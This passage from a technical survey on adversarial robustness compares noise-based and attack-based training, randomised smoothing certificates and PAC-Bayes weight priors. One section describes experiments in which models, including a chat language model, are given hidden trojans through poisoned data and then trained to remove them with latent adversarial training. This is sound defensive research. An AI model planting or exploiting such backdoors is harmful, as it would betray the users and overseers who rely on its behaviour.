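The Gaussian penalty grows with the square of the gradient norm $\|g\|$, while an attack raises a linear loss by $r\|g\|$. This is because an attack shifts every image by the same distance $r$, while the Gaussian shift is longer where the loss is steeper. If one image's gradient is ten times as large as another's, its Gaussian penalty is 100 times as large, but the attack raises its loss by only ten times as much.

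As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears. Ordinary noise training on a linear loss has no effect at all, because the rises and falls cancel. More generally, for small β,

$$L_\beta\approx\mathbb E\,\ell(x+\delta)+\frac\beta2\,\mathrm{Var}\,\ell(x+\delta),$$

so the first effect of β is to penalise losses that vary under noise. As β grows, the Gaussian penalty increases without limit. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, give the reason: a Gaussian has no boundary, so the worst perturbation can be arbitrarily far from the image.

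To approach the worst case of a stated threat model, the prior has to stay inside the allowed set. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, use a uniform distribution over the ball of radius $r$ and write η for 1/β. They proved that their loss converges to the exact worst-case loss as η goes to zero. They also derived its form for small balls and smooth losses. If $r$ is much smaller than η, the loss adds a penalty on the variance of the slope in random directions. For an ℓ2 ball, this equals

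$$\frac{\beta r^2\|g\|^2}{2(n+2)},$$

which is the Gaussian penalty with $\sigma^2=r^2/(n+2)$. If $r$ is much larger than η, the loss adds $r\|g\|$, the penalty of a worst-case attack. Ratios in between give a mixture of the two.

The dimension again determines how large β must be. For a linear loss with $\|g\|=1$ on a 3,072-dimensional input and a ball of radius 0.5, β = 100 gives less than 1% of the worst-case increase, and reaching half takes a β of about 10,000. A β that looks extreme in the example with the bad 1% can therefore be nearly the same as plain noise on an image.

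### Estimating the average from samples

A designer has to estimate $L_\beta$ for a real network, and random samples from the prior give poor estimates when β is large. In the earlier example, 100 samples have a 37% chance of missing the bad 1% entirely, which makes the estimate 0 for every β. Because the logarithm is concave, the estimate is too low on average for any finite number of samples. When the samples do include a bad perturbation, it can dominate the gradient. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) note in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that the gradient becomes unstable for large β when training deep networks.

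Rice and colleagues propose a related scale, the $q$-norm $(\mathbb E\,\ell^q)^{1/q}$, which applies the exponential average to the logarithm of the loss. It equals the average loss at $q=1$ and approaches the maximum as $q$ grows. They estimate it with a Markov chain that starts from the prior and gradually follows the gradient towards high-loss perturbations. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the chain. This method is much better than random sampling for large $q$, but it takes many gradient steps per image, and they regard it mainly as a tool for evaluation. At large $q$ the sampler behaves much like an attack, so it can also miss high-loss perturbations that the gradient does not lead to.

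Wang and colleagues instead keep random samples and control the error by combining estimates from small and large sample sets. They prove that training with their loss converges, which nobody can guarantee for PGD on a neural network. For small η, they recommend replacing the KL cost with a quadratic one, which is numerically more stable and gives zero weight to low-loss perturbations.

Neither β nor $q$ has a clear relationship to the trained network's robustness, a problem that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still lists. Robey and colleagues therefore replace them with a tolerance, the share of perturbations that the loss may ignore. In the example, a tolerance of 2% gives a loss of 0 and a tolerance of 0.5% gives 5. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training. The argument is convincing for random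 faults such as sensor noise. But an attacker looks for the rare perturbations on purpose, and in 3,072 dimensions the harmful ones may be far rarer than any tolerance that sampling can check.

### Computing the noise average without samples

Under Gaussian noise, some averages have exact formulas. If a ReLU's input is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, its average output is

$$m\,\Phi(m/s)+s\,\varphi(m/s),$$

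where φ is the standard normal density. A neuron with $m=-1$ and $s=1$ is inactive on the clean image, but its average output under noise is 0.083. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, apply this formula at the first ReLU layer and pass the averages through the remaining layers as if those were linear. This gives an approximate average for the logits in one extra forward pass. Their penalty is the ordinary loss evaluated at these average logits.

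In most of their experiments with small image classifiers, the penalty gave more robustness to noise than adding 3 to 21 times as many noisy images to the training set. The penalty is a reasonable way to save computation, but it is a weak substitute for worst-case perturbations. Because cross-entropy is convex, the loss at the average logits cannot exceed the average loss under noise. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, noise makes the correct class lead by 5 half the time and trail by 1 the other half. The average lead is 2, which gives a loss of 0.13, but the average loss is 0.66 and the loss in the bad half is 1.31. In a linear network, the average logits equal the clean ones, so the penalty adds nothing to the clean loss.

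### What each choice misses

A Gaussian prior misses directions that are harmful but rare. More samples hardly help when only one step in 70 million has a tenth of the worst-case effect, and a low error rate under noise is weak evidence against thin error regions like the layer described above. If the application faces only random disturbances, missing these directions is not a problem, and the noise average is the quantity to minimise.

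Adversarial sampling covers only the perturbations that the attack finds within the threat model. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ attacks was 78% accurate in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round pixels towards black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. Its errors did not form anything like a half-space, so its robustness to small attacks did not make it robust to noise.

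Worst-case perturbations are better than Gaussian noise for training against an attacker with a stated budget. Noise is still useful as a check because it needs no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that resists PGD but does no better in noise than an ordinary network should therefore be checked for gradient masking. The digit classifier gave this result even though its resistance to small ℓ∞ changes was real, so the result is only a warning.

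## Comparing models trained on noise with models trained on attacks

In published tests, networks trained on noise do much better when the deployed classifier also adds noise to its input and takes a vote over the results. Without that added noise and voting, networks trained on attacks resist attacks better than those trained on noise. Most comparisons change the deployed classifier or the test along with the training perturbations, so their headline numbers often cannot be compared directly.

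### Stability training and noise at test time

Gaussian augmentation adds noise to each training image, keeps the correct label and minimises the ordinary loss. Stability training instead penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean image and on a noisy copy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used the loss

$$\ell(x)+\gamma\Big(-\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x')\Big),\qquad x'\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2I).$$

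The term in brackets is the KL penalty from TRADES plus the entropy of the clean prediction, so minimising it favours confident predictions as well as stable ones. For a two-class network that predicts 50:50 on every input, the KL penalty is zero but the entropy is ln 2, so the term is still about 0.69.

The classifier of Li and colleagues also adds noise at test time, running the network on many noisy copies of the image and returning the most frequent answer. They compared it with TRADES on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ changes they used PGD, and for ℓ2 changes they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. Both attacks averaged their gradients over the noise, so that randomness would not make the classifier seem more robust than it was. The noise-based classifier was slightly less accurate than TRADES under small attacks and more accurate under large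 ones.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of training. On CIFAR-10 the noise had a standard deviation of 100/255 per input value, and when the experimenters removed the noise, the classifier became vulnerable. They say that stability training alone does not make a network robust. TRADES normally trains for one ℓ∞ radius, so ℓ2 attacks and larger radii test it outside its threat model.

### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

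Voting over noisy copies is called randomised smoothing. If $f$ is the base network's answer, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change of ℓ2 length below

$$R=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

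alters the answer of $g$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. With two classes this becomes $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The proof for two classes looks for the base network that would be easiest to attack. An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the centre of the noise by δ. Among all networks that give the top answer with probability $p_A$ around the original image, the one that loses most of that probability after the move has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability falls to

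$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.25 and $p_A=0.99$, the certified radius is 0.58. After a move of 0.5, the top answer still wins at least 63% of the votes. The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture or weights. No larger radius is possible without further knowledge of the network, because the network with the flat boundary may be the real one.

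The same formula can badly overestimate an ordinary network's distance to the nearest error. It gave 0.34 instead of 0.05 for the thin layer of errors in the previous section. But 0.34 is a valid guarantee for the smoothed classifier. An attacker who moves the image into the middle of the layer raises the error rate among noisy copies only from 0.035% to 0.040%, so the vote hardly changes.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower confidence limit. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, unlike certificates from IBP or branch and bound. The sample size also caps the radius at 3.8σ, because the lower limit on $p_A$ is 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

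The base network has to recognise noisy images, which at this noise level look very different from its ordinary training data, so Cohen and colleagues trained it with Gaussian augmentation. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, but certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

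### Augmentation against a consistency penalty

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give the cleanest comparison of two ways to train on noise, in an appendix to *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 once with Gaussian augmentation and once with stability training, using the same noise level (σ = 0.25), training settings and certificate. Compared with augmentation, stability training lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points but raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 by 13 points. On a Wide ResNet 28-10, augmentation gave higher certified accuracy at radii below 0.25, and stability training did at radii above it.

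The ranking changes with the radius because certifying a larger radius requires the correct answer on more of the noisy copies. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.25 requires 84% of them, and a radius of 0.5 requires 98%. A penalty that makes outputs agree can raise that share from 90% to 98% on easy images, while losing the correct majority on some images where the vote was close. Carmon and colleagues used a penalty weight of 6 throughout and note that other weights would trade accuracy at small radii against accuracy at large ones.

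In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), adding such a penalty to plain augmentation gave certified robustness comparable to or better than that of more elaborate training methods. Adding it to one of the strongest methods on CIFAR-10 raised the average certified radius only from 0.785 to 0.799. A later section discusses the flaws of that measure.

### One penalty with noise or with an attack

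The main experiments of Carmon and colleagues compare two training methods that differ almost only in the perturbation distribution. Both add the same KL penalty, with weight 6, to the loss on clean images. One evaluates the penalty at the output of a PGD attack, as TRADES does, and the other at a random noisy copy. Both use a Wide ResNet 28-10, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and another 500,000 unlabelled images, to which an ordinary classifier assigned labels.

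| | Attack version | Noise version |
|---|---|---|
| Training perturbation | ten-step PGD, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Gaussian, σ = 0.25 |
| Weight updates | 39,000 | 156,000 |
| Training time | 112 GPU-hours | 80 GPU-hours |
| Deployed classifier | the network itself | vote over noisy copies |
| Clean accuracy | 89.7% | 80.7% |
| Robustness test | tuned PGD attack, ℓ∞, 8/255 | certificate, ℓ∞, 2/255 |
| Accuracy in that test | 62.5% | 63.8% |

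The last row doesn't show which version is more robust. The attack version was tested on changes four times as large, but only those that PGD found. The noise version has a guarantee against every change up to 2/255, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.435 contains all of them.

The smoothing certificate could not settle the question at 8/255 either. Covering all ℓ∞ changes of that size requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.25 and the 10,000 samples per image that Carmon and colleagues used, the largest possible radius is 0.80, whatever the model's weights. A certified accuracy of zero at 8/255 would therefore result from the noise level and the sample size. A fair comparison would run the same strong attack on both deployed classifiers at several radii.

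Both versions used the extra images, so they confound comparisons with other papers but not between the two columns. Without them, the noise version certified 58.6%. The attack version, trained with settings closer to those of TRADES, showed robust overfitting and needed early stopping to reach 54.1% under the tuned attack. Noise training did not overfit in this way, but in a further test on a smaller network it was more sensitive to irrelevant images, and got worse when 20% or fewer of the unlabelled images belonged to CIFAR-10's classes.

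### Attacking the smoothed classifier

For a smoothed classifier, noise and attacks are not alternatives. The Gaussian is part of the deployed classifier, and an attacker can only choose where to centre it. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) introduced a training method, SmoothAdv, that prepares the network for this. It looks for the change

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r}\ -\log\ \mathbb E_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\ p_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta+\eta)$$

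and trains the network on noisy copies of the attacked image. Gaussian augmentation is the case $r=0$. The training distribution is thus a Gaussian with a shifted centre, the same shape as the adversary's best distribution for a linear loss in the previous section.

The order of the logarithm and the average matters. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. If an attack lowers the second probability to 0.001, the average of the two losses rises by 2.3, but the loss of the average probability rises by only 0.10. The vote depends on the average probability, so maximising the average loss would favour attacks that make an already misclassified copy even worse. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, note that attacks on the average loss had proved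 ineffective in practice.

According to *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, smoothed classifiers trained on attacks consistently beat all earlier provable ℓ2 defences, including the Gaussian augmentation of Cohen and colleagues, by a significant margin on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Gaussian augmentation uses the same smoothing and certificate, so comparing the two methods gives much better evidence for training on attacks than comparing an attacked network with a certified one.

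Two differences besides the attack may contribute to the gain. Feng and colleagues point out that SmoothAdv also used several noisy copies of each training image, where earlier work had used one. It also needs more computation, because every attack step requires a gradient for each noisy copy. A control model trained on the same number of noisy copies without an attack, for the same computing time, would isolate the attack's effect.

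Feng and colleagues also designed a regulariser that works with either kind of training. It averages the class probabilities over the noisy copies of an image and penalises the probability of the most likely wrong class. On a correctly classified image, this lowers $p_B$ and so enlarges the certified radius. They report that the regulariser improved certified robustness whether the model was trained on plain noise or on attacks, so it can add robustness beyond what training on attacks provides.

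### Tighter certificates without retraining

A better certificate can raise certified accuracy without any change to the network. Li and colleagues' earlier formula for the certified radius used a different measure of the distance between distributions. If the top answer gets 99% of the votes, the runner-up gets 1% and σ is 0.25, their formula gives a radius of 0.48, while the later formula gives 0.58. A reader who compared the two papers' certified accuracies would wrongly attribute part of this difference to training.

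Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, describe a persistent gap between the robustness certified by smoothing and that measured by attacks. One cause is a common shortcut that replaces the runner-up's probability with $1-p_A$, where $p_A$ is the top answer's probability. If the top answer gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the shortcut certifies nothing because $p_A$ is below one half, but the full formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.18.

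The full formula needs confidence limits for several classes at once. With 1,000 classes and a total risk of error of 0.1%, the standard correction allows each class a risk of only 0.0001%, which makes the limits very wide. Delattre and colleagues use a first set of samples to merge unlikely classes into one group. If three groups remain, each can have a risk of 0.033%, so the limits are much tighter.

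They also derive a certificate that uses the base network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. Networks trained with noise tend to have a low constant near the data, which fits the earlier result that noise penalises the Jacobian in every direction. Such a certificate may help some training methods more than others, so experimenters who compare training distributions should recompute every result with the same certificate, σ and number of samples.

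### Learning the perturbation distribution

Adversarial distributional training lets the adversary choose a whole distribution inside the allowed set. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, train on

$$\max_\rho\Big\{\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\rho}\,\ell(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal H(\rho)\Big\},$$

where the entropy $\mathcal H$ is larger for more spread-out distributions. Without the entropy term, the adversary would put all its weight on the worst perturbation. Apart from a constant, the entropy equals minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the allowed set. The formula is therefore the dual form from the previous section with a uniform prior and λ = 1/β.

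In the simplest version, each perturbation is $\epsilon\tanh(u)$, where $u$ is Gaussian with a separate mean and standard deviation for each input value. The tanh function keeps each change below ε. For every training image, the method takes seven gradient steps on these means and standard deviations, with five random samples per step.

The table compares this version with training on PGD. Dong and colleagues count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in a set that includes 100-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner loss. The first three rows use a Wide ResNet 28-10 and the last a Wide ResNet 34-10. All figures are percentages.

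| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean, PGD | Clean, learned distribution | Robust, PGD | Robust, learned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.91 | 86.89 | 48.26 | 50.56 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 61.45 | 62.70 | 24.49 | 27.13 |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 95.07 | 95.70 | 73.38 | 75.55 |
| CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss, 0.031 | 84.02 | 84.66 | 52.64 | 54.21 |

Robust accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Computing time is a possible confound, because five samples per step make the method about five times slower than PGD training with the same number of steps. A faster version uses one sample per step and a second network that predicts the distribution from the image. It still reached 50.04% on CIFAR-10, so most of the gain does not depend on the additional samples.

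Tuning the baseline mattered more. When Dong and colleagues gave both methods early stopping and a better penalty on weight size, the gain under 100-step PGD was 0.8 points, compared with 2.3 in the original set-up. The larger network in that test may also have contributed to the difference.

The learned distribution is almost as concentrated on harmful perturbations as an attack is, so these results do not favour random noise. When used to attack the PGD-trained network, it reduced accuracy to 49.97%, compared with 50.03% for twenty-step PGD. Its samples were more varied, with an average ℓ2 distance of 1.95 between them, compared with 1.56 for PGD from random starting points. Raising λ increased the variety and generally improved robustness, but too large a λ reduced robustness. The gain therefore probably comes from variety among strong perturbations.

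In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) draw training samples from a distribution that favours high-loss points close to the original image. They report robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that matches or exceeds that of several leading methods.

### Probabilistic robustness and the choice of test

Probabilistic robustness is the share of allowed perturbations under which a network classifies an input correctly. It suits the tolerance that Robey and colleagues proposed, which lets a network fail on a small share of perturbations, such as 0.1%. A network that resists every allowed perturbation meets this tolerance, but a network that meets it can still be far from robust to worst-case perturbations.

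A linear classifier can be 99.9% robust in the probabilistic sense and still be fooled by a change too small to store in an ordinary image file. For example, a classifier might have weights of equal size for all 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, and make errors on exactly 0.1% of perturbations drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. These perturbations change the classifier's score randomly, and the decision boundary is about 3.1 standard deviations of that change away. A worst-case attack of the same radius shifts the score by 96 standard deviations, so it needs only 3.2% of that radius to reach the boundary, or about a quarter of one brightness step.

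The ranking of models trained on noise and models trained on attacks can reverse when the test changes from random to worst-case perturbations. It can also reverse when random noise falls outside the set of allowed perturbations, as the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues suggests.

Rankings between attack-based methods are more stable. The distribution-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Dong and colleagues beat the PGD-trained one under PGD and under all three kinds of learned distribution. They also beat it under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. The simplest version scored 56.27% there, and the PGD-trained network scored 54.37%. But all these tests search for the worst change at one ℓ∞ radius, so they do not show that the distribution-trained networks would also do better in random noise or under a smoothing certificate.

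### Random and adversarial changes inside language models

Text consists of discrete symbols, so an attacker cannot change it by a small amount, as they can with pixels. Researchers instead perturb a language model's embeddings (the vectors that represent its input words) or the activations of a hidden layer. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks on hidden activations with attacks on the input or embeddings, and includes a baseline of random changes to the hidden activations with the same norm as the attacks.

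The experimenters tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the text classifier DeBERTa-v3-large and the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat. Each model first learned hidden faults, called trojans, from poisoned data, then trained on clean data with one of the three kinds of perturbation. They varied the perturbation size and plotted performance on clean data against robustness to new attacks and against removal of the trojans.

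On ImageNet, attacks on hidden activations (latent attacks) gave the best trade-offs throughout. No network trained on random changes or input attacks lay on the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one measure without being worse on another. On text classification, latent attacks had a smaller advantage, which held where clean and robust performance were both fairly high but not everywhere. On one of two datasets, attacks on embeddings removed trojans from the chat model better than latent attacks did. In some configurations, all three methods made a trojan harder to remove.

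Random perturbations are weaker than adversarial ones of the same norm. Llama-2-7b represents each token by 4,096 numbers in every hidden layer, so for a linear loss, a random change to one token's activations has about 1/64 of the effect of the worst change with the same ℓ2 norm. Varying the perturbation size over the same range for both methods does not remove this difference. Latent attacks also take several gradient steps, while the random baseline takes none. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by looking for good clean and robust performance.

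The experiment is good evidence that random changes of the same norm are a weak substitute for latent attacks, at least on images. It does not show whether larger random changes would close the gap. An experimenter could test this by making the random changes larger until both methods reduce clean performance by the same amount, then comparing robustness at equal computing time.

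## Assuming a Gaussian prior on weights or representations

A designer can assume a Gaussian distribution for a network's weights or internal representations instead of for changes to its input. If the proof of a bound relies on this assumption, the bound may fail for networks that violate it, but if the assumption only gives the bound a simple formula, violating it makes the bound looser, not wrong. In both cases, only tests can show whether the resulting penalty makes the network more robust.

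### From a PAC-Bayes bound to weight decay

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones. A PAC-Bayes bound limits this gap for a network with random weights. The weights come from a distribution $Q$, which training may choose freely, and the bound compares $Q$ with a prior $P$, which the designer must fix before seeing the data. Let $R(w)$ be the average worst-case loss on new images and $\hat R(w)$ the average on the $m$ training images. For losses between 0 and $B$, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, give the bound

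$$\mathbb E_{Q}R(w)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{Q}\hat R(w)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\beta}+\frac{\beta B^2}{8m}+\frac{\log(1/\tau)}{\beta}.$$

For any β > 0 fixed in advance, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\tau$ over the choice of training images. Cross-entropy has no upper limit $B$, so it needs a variant of the theorem with further conditions.

The proof works for any prior, and a Gaussian is popular because the KL term then has a closed form. Take $P=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$ and $Q=\mathcal N(\theta,\sigma^2I)$, where θ is the vector of trained weights. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at $w$ is

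$$\frac{\|w\|^2-\|w-\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $d$ weights, the average of $\|w\|^2$ under $Q$ is $\|\theta\|^2+d\sigma^2$, and the average of $\|w-\theta\|^2$ is $d\sigma^2$. The difference is $\|\theta\|^2$, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\beta}=\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\beta\sigma^2}.$$

This penalty on squared weights is weight decay, which most training recipes already include. The penalty depends on the prior. With Laplace distributions of scale $s$, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians, a weight $\theta$ contributes $|\theta|/s+e^{-|\theta|/s}-1$ to the KL term. For large weights, this is almost proportional to $|\theta|$.

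### The trace of the Hessian

The bound also contains the average training loss under random weights. Write $w=\theta+u$, where $u$ is Gaussian noise, and let $H$ now be the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights. In a second-order expansion, the linear term averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb E\,\hat R(\theta+u)\approx\hat R(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

The trace adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions, so the bound is lower for weights around which the loss is flat, other things being equal. Suppose two sets of weights have equal length, training losses of 0.50 and 0.52, and traces of 100 and 20. With σ² = 0.001, the trace terms are 0.05 and 0.01, so the bound is lower for the second set although its training loss is higher.

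Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, turned this bound into a training method. They let $Q$ have a different variance for each weight. For a weight with curvature $h$, the best variance is $\sigma^2/(1+\beta\sigma^2h)$. Using it replaces $\sigma^2h/2$ in the bound with $\log(1+\beta\sigma^2h)/(2\beta)$, which is never larger, so the simple trace penalty overstates this part of the bound.

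Computing the trace for a whole network takes too much time, and random estimates of it were too noisy for training. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise only the last layer, where the trace has an exact formula. If $v$ is the vector of features that enters the last layer on an attacked image and $p_k$ are the class probabilities, the trace for that image is

$$\|v\|^2\sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

The network can reduce this penalty by shrinking its features or by becoming more confident. The penalty does not depend on the correct label, so confidence in a wrong answer also reduces it, and only the main loss discourages such misplaced confidence.

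Wang and colleagues also proved that, in ReLU networks, each layer's curvature has an upper limit that depends on the layer above and the size of the weights between them. On a toy problem with 500 points and a three-layer network, penalising only the last layer reduced the trace of the whole network almost as much as penalising every layer.

The main experiments used large vision transformers pretrained on another dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack's two PGD-based attacks, with ε = 4/255 for ImageNet and about 8/255 for CIFAR.

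| Dataset and network | Training loss | Clean, no penalty | Clean, trace penalty | Robust, no penalty | Robust, trace penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B16 | PGD | 72.2 | 71.3 | 39.0 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet, ViT-L16 | PGD | 75.4 | 75.8 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-L16 | TRADES | 77.8 | 70.1 | 40.9 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L16 | PGD | 87.4 | 87.0 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Hybrid-L16 | PGD | 88.0 | 88.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 |
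| CIFAR-100, Hybrid-L16 | TRADES | 61.3 | 66.4 | 30.6 | 34.1 |

The ImageNet gains are large compared with the standard error of 0.2 points, although that figure covers only the choice of test images, not variation between training runs. Most of the CIFAR differences are too small to mean much. With TRADES on ImageNet, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by almost eight points, but reducing the weight of the TRADES term from 6 to 1 gave 78.7% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy, both higher than without the penalty. The penalty hardly changed memory use and slowed training by about 5%.

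The best weight for the trace penalty on ImageNet was 5 × 10⁻⁴. In theory, the weight is σ²/2, and Wang and colleagues suggest setting σ² to one divided by the number of inputs to the layer. The last layer of ViT-L16 has 1,024 inputs, so the theoretical weight is 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, though the close match may be luck.

The Gaussian assumption is made for convenience. The bound does not require trained weights to be Gaussian, and a poorly chosen prior makes the KL term large without invalidating the bound. The guarantee fails instead because the method drops higher-order terms, ignores the curvature of most layers and replaces the true worst-case loss with a PGD estimate. A flat loss surface may still be useful without the guarantee.

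### Correlated weights

The calculation above gives each weight independent noise. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, call this assumption unrealistic and allow correlations within each layer. If the noise has variance σ² for every weight and correlation matrix $C$, the KL term becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12\log\det C.$$

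For two weights with correlation $\rho$, the new term is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$, which is zero for independent weights and 0.83 for $\rho=0.9$. The full bound of Jin and colleagues also grows with the largest eigenvalues of matrices derived from $C$. Their method, S²O, therefore penalises correlations, which pushes the weights towards independence, although the proof does not assume independence.

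Penalising every correlation may be too strict, because a correlation that matches the curvature of the loss can tighten the bound. Xu and Zhang show that correlated noise with covariance $\Sigma$ raises the average training loss by $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$. Suppose two weights each have curvature 10, with 9 in the off-diagonal entries of $H$, so the loss rises steeply when both weights increase together. With σ² = 0.001, independent noise raises the loss by 0.010, while noise with a correlation of −0.9 raises it by only 0.002. At β = 50,000, the number of CIFAR-10 training images, this correlation adds less than 0.00002 to the KL part of the bound.

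Jin and colleagues derive their penalty from their theorem through several approximations. They replace the terms in the bound with the sum of the squared correlations, and justify this with a proof for equal correlations and simulations for other cases. They then estimate the correlations from the inverse Hessian and keep only the part that depends on the activations entering each layer. S²O therefore penalises a statistic of the activations on clean and attacked images.

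Adding S²O to PGD training of a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.41% to 83.65%, accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 52.77% to 55.11%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 48.3%. Training took 19% longer. Robust accuracy fell slightly on the training images and rose on the test images, so the gap between them shrank from 9.56 to 6.39 points, as expected of a method based on a generalisation bound. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap further but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 46.5%, below the baseline, although PGD accuracy remained above it.

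S²O also improved TRADES on a WideResNet, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.7% to 54.1%. It didn't help when training already included adversarial weight perturbation, which trains against the most harmful small change to the weights. Accuracy was 56.2% without S²O and 55.9% with it. Wang and colleagues tested S²O with PGD training on vision transformers, where it raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 44.1% to 46.2% for the larger network and left it at 39.0% for the smaller one. Their trace penalty, which assumes independent weights, did better on both networks, so the more realistic assumption in S²O's proof did not lead to a better penalty.

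### How informative the bounds are

Most bounds on robust error exceed 100% for networks of practical size, which makes them useless. Many contain the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. If a network has ten layers and each can double the length of its input, this product is 1,024.

Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, computed the first bounds below 100% for neural networks under attack. They combine random weights with randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of the image. An image counts as an error unless the vote is correct and its certified ℓ2 radius is at least as large as the attack. If $\hat p$ is the measured error rate on the $m$ training images, the bound is the largest true error rate $p$ that satisfies

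$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p,p)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(2\sqrt m/\tau)}{m},$$

where kl compares two coin flips with these probabilities. For a measured error of 30%, 50,000 images, τ = 0.01 and a KL term of 1,000, the bound is about 40%. (The complete method adds small corrections for random sampling.)

Keeping the KL term this small is difficult. The CIFAR-10 network had 41 million weights, and the prior variances that worked best were between 0.01 and 0.015. At a variance of 0.01, moving every weight by 0.01 from the centre of the prior gives a KL term of 205,000, and the bound in the example rises to 99.9%. Mustafa and colleagues therefore learned the centre of the prior from data, which is valid if the errors in the bound are counted on different data. Their CIFAR-10 network did no better than random guessing without a learned prior, but with one, the bounds were only slightly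 above the certified error rates on test images.

These bounds do not cover an ordinary PGD-trained network, which has fixed weights and no vote. They hold only for ℓ2 attacks. Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours on eight GPUs. The Gaussian weights again simplify the KL term. The proof requires the input noise to be Gaussian, but the designer adds that noise and so knows its distribution.

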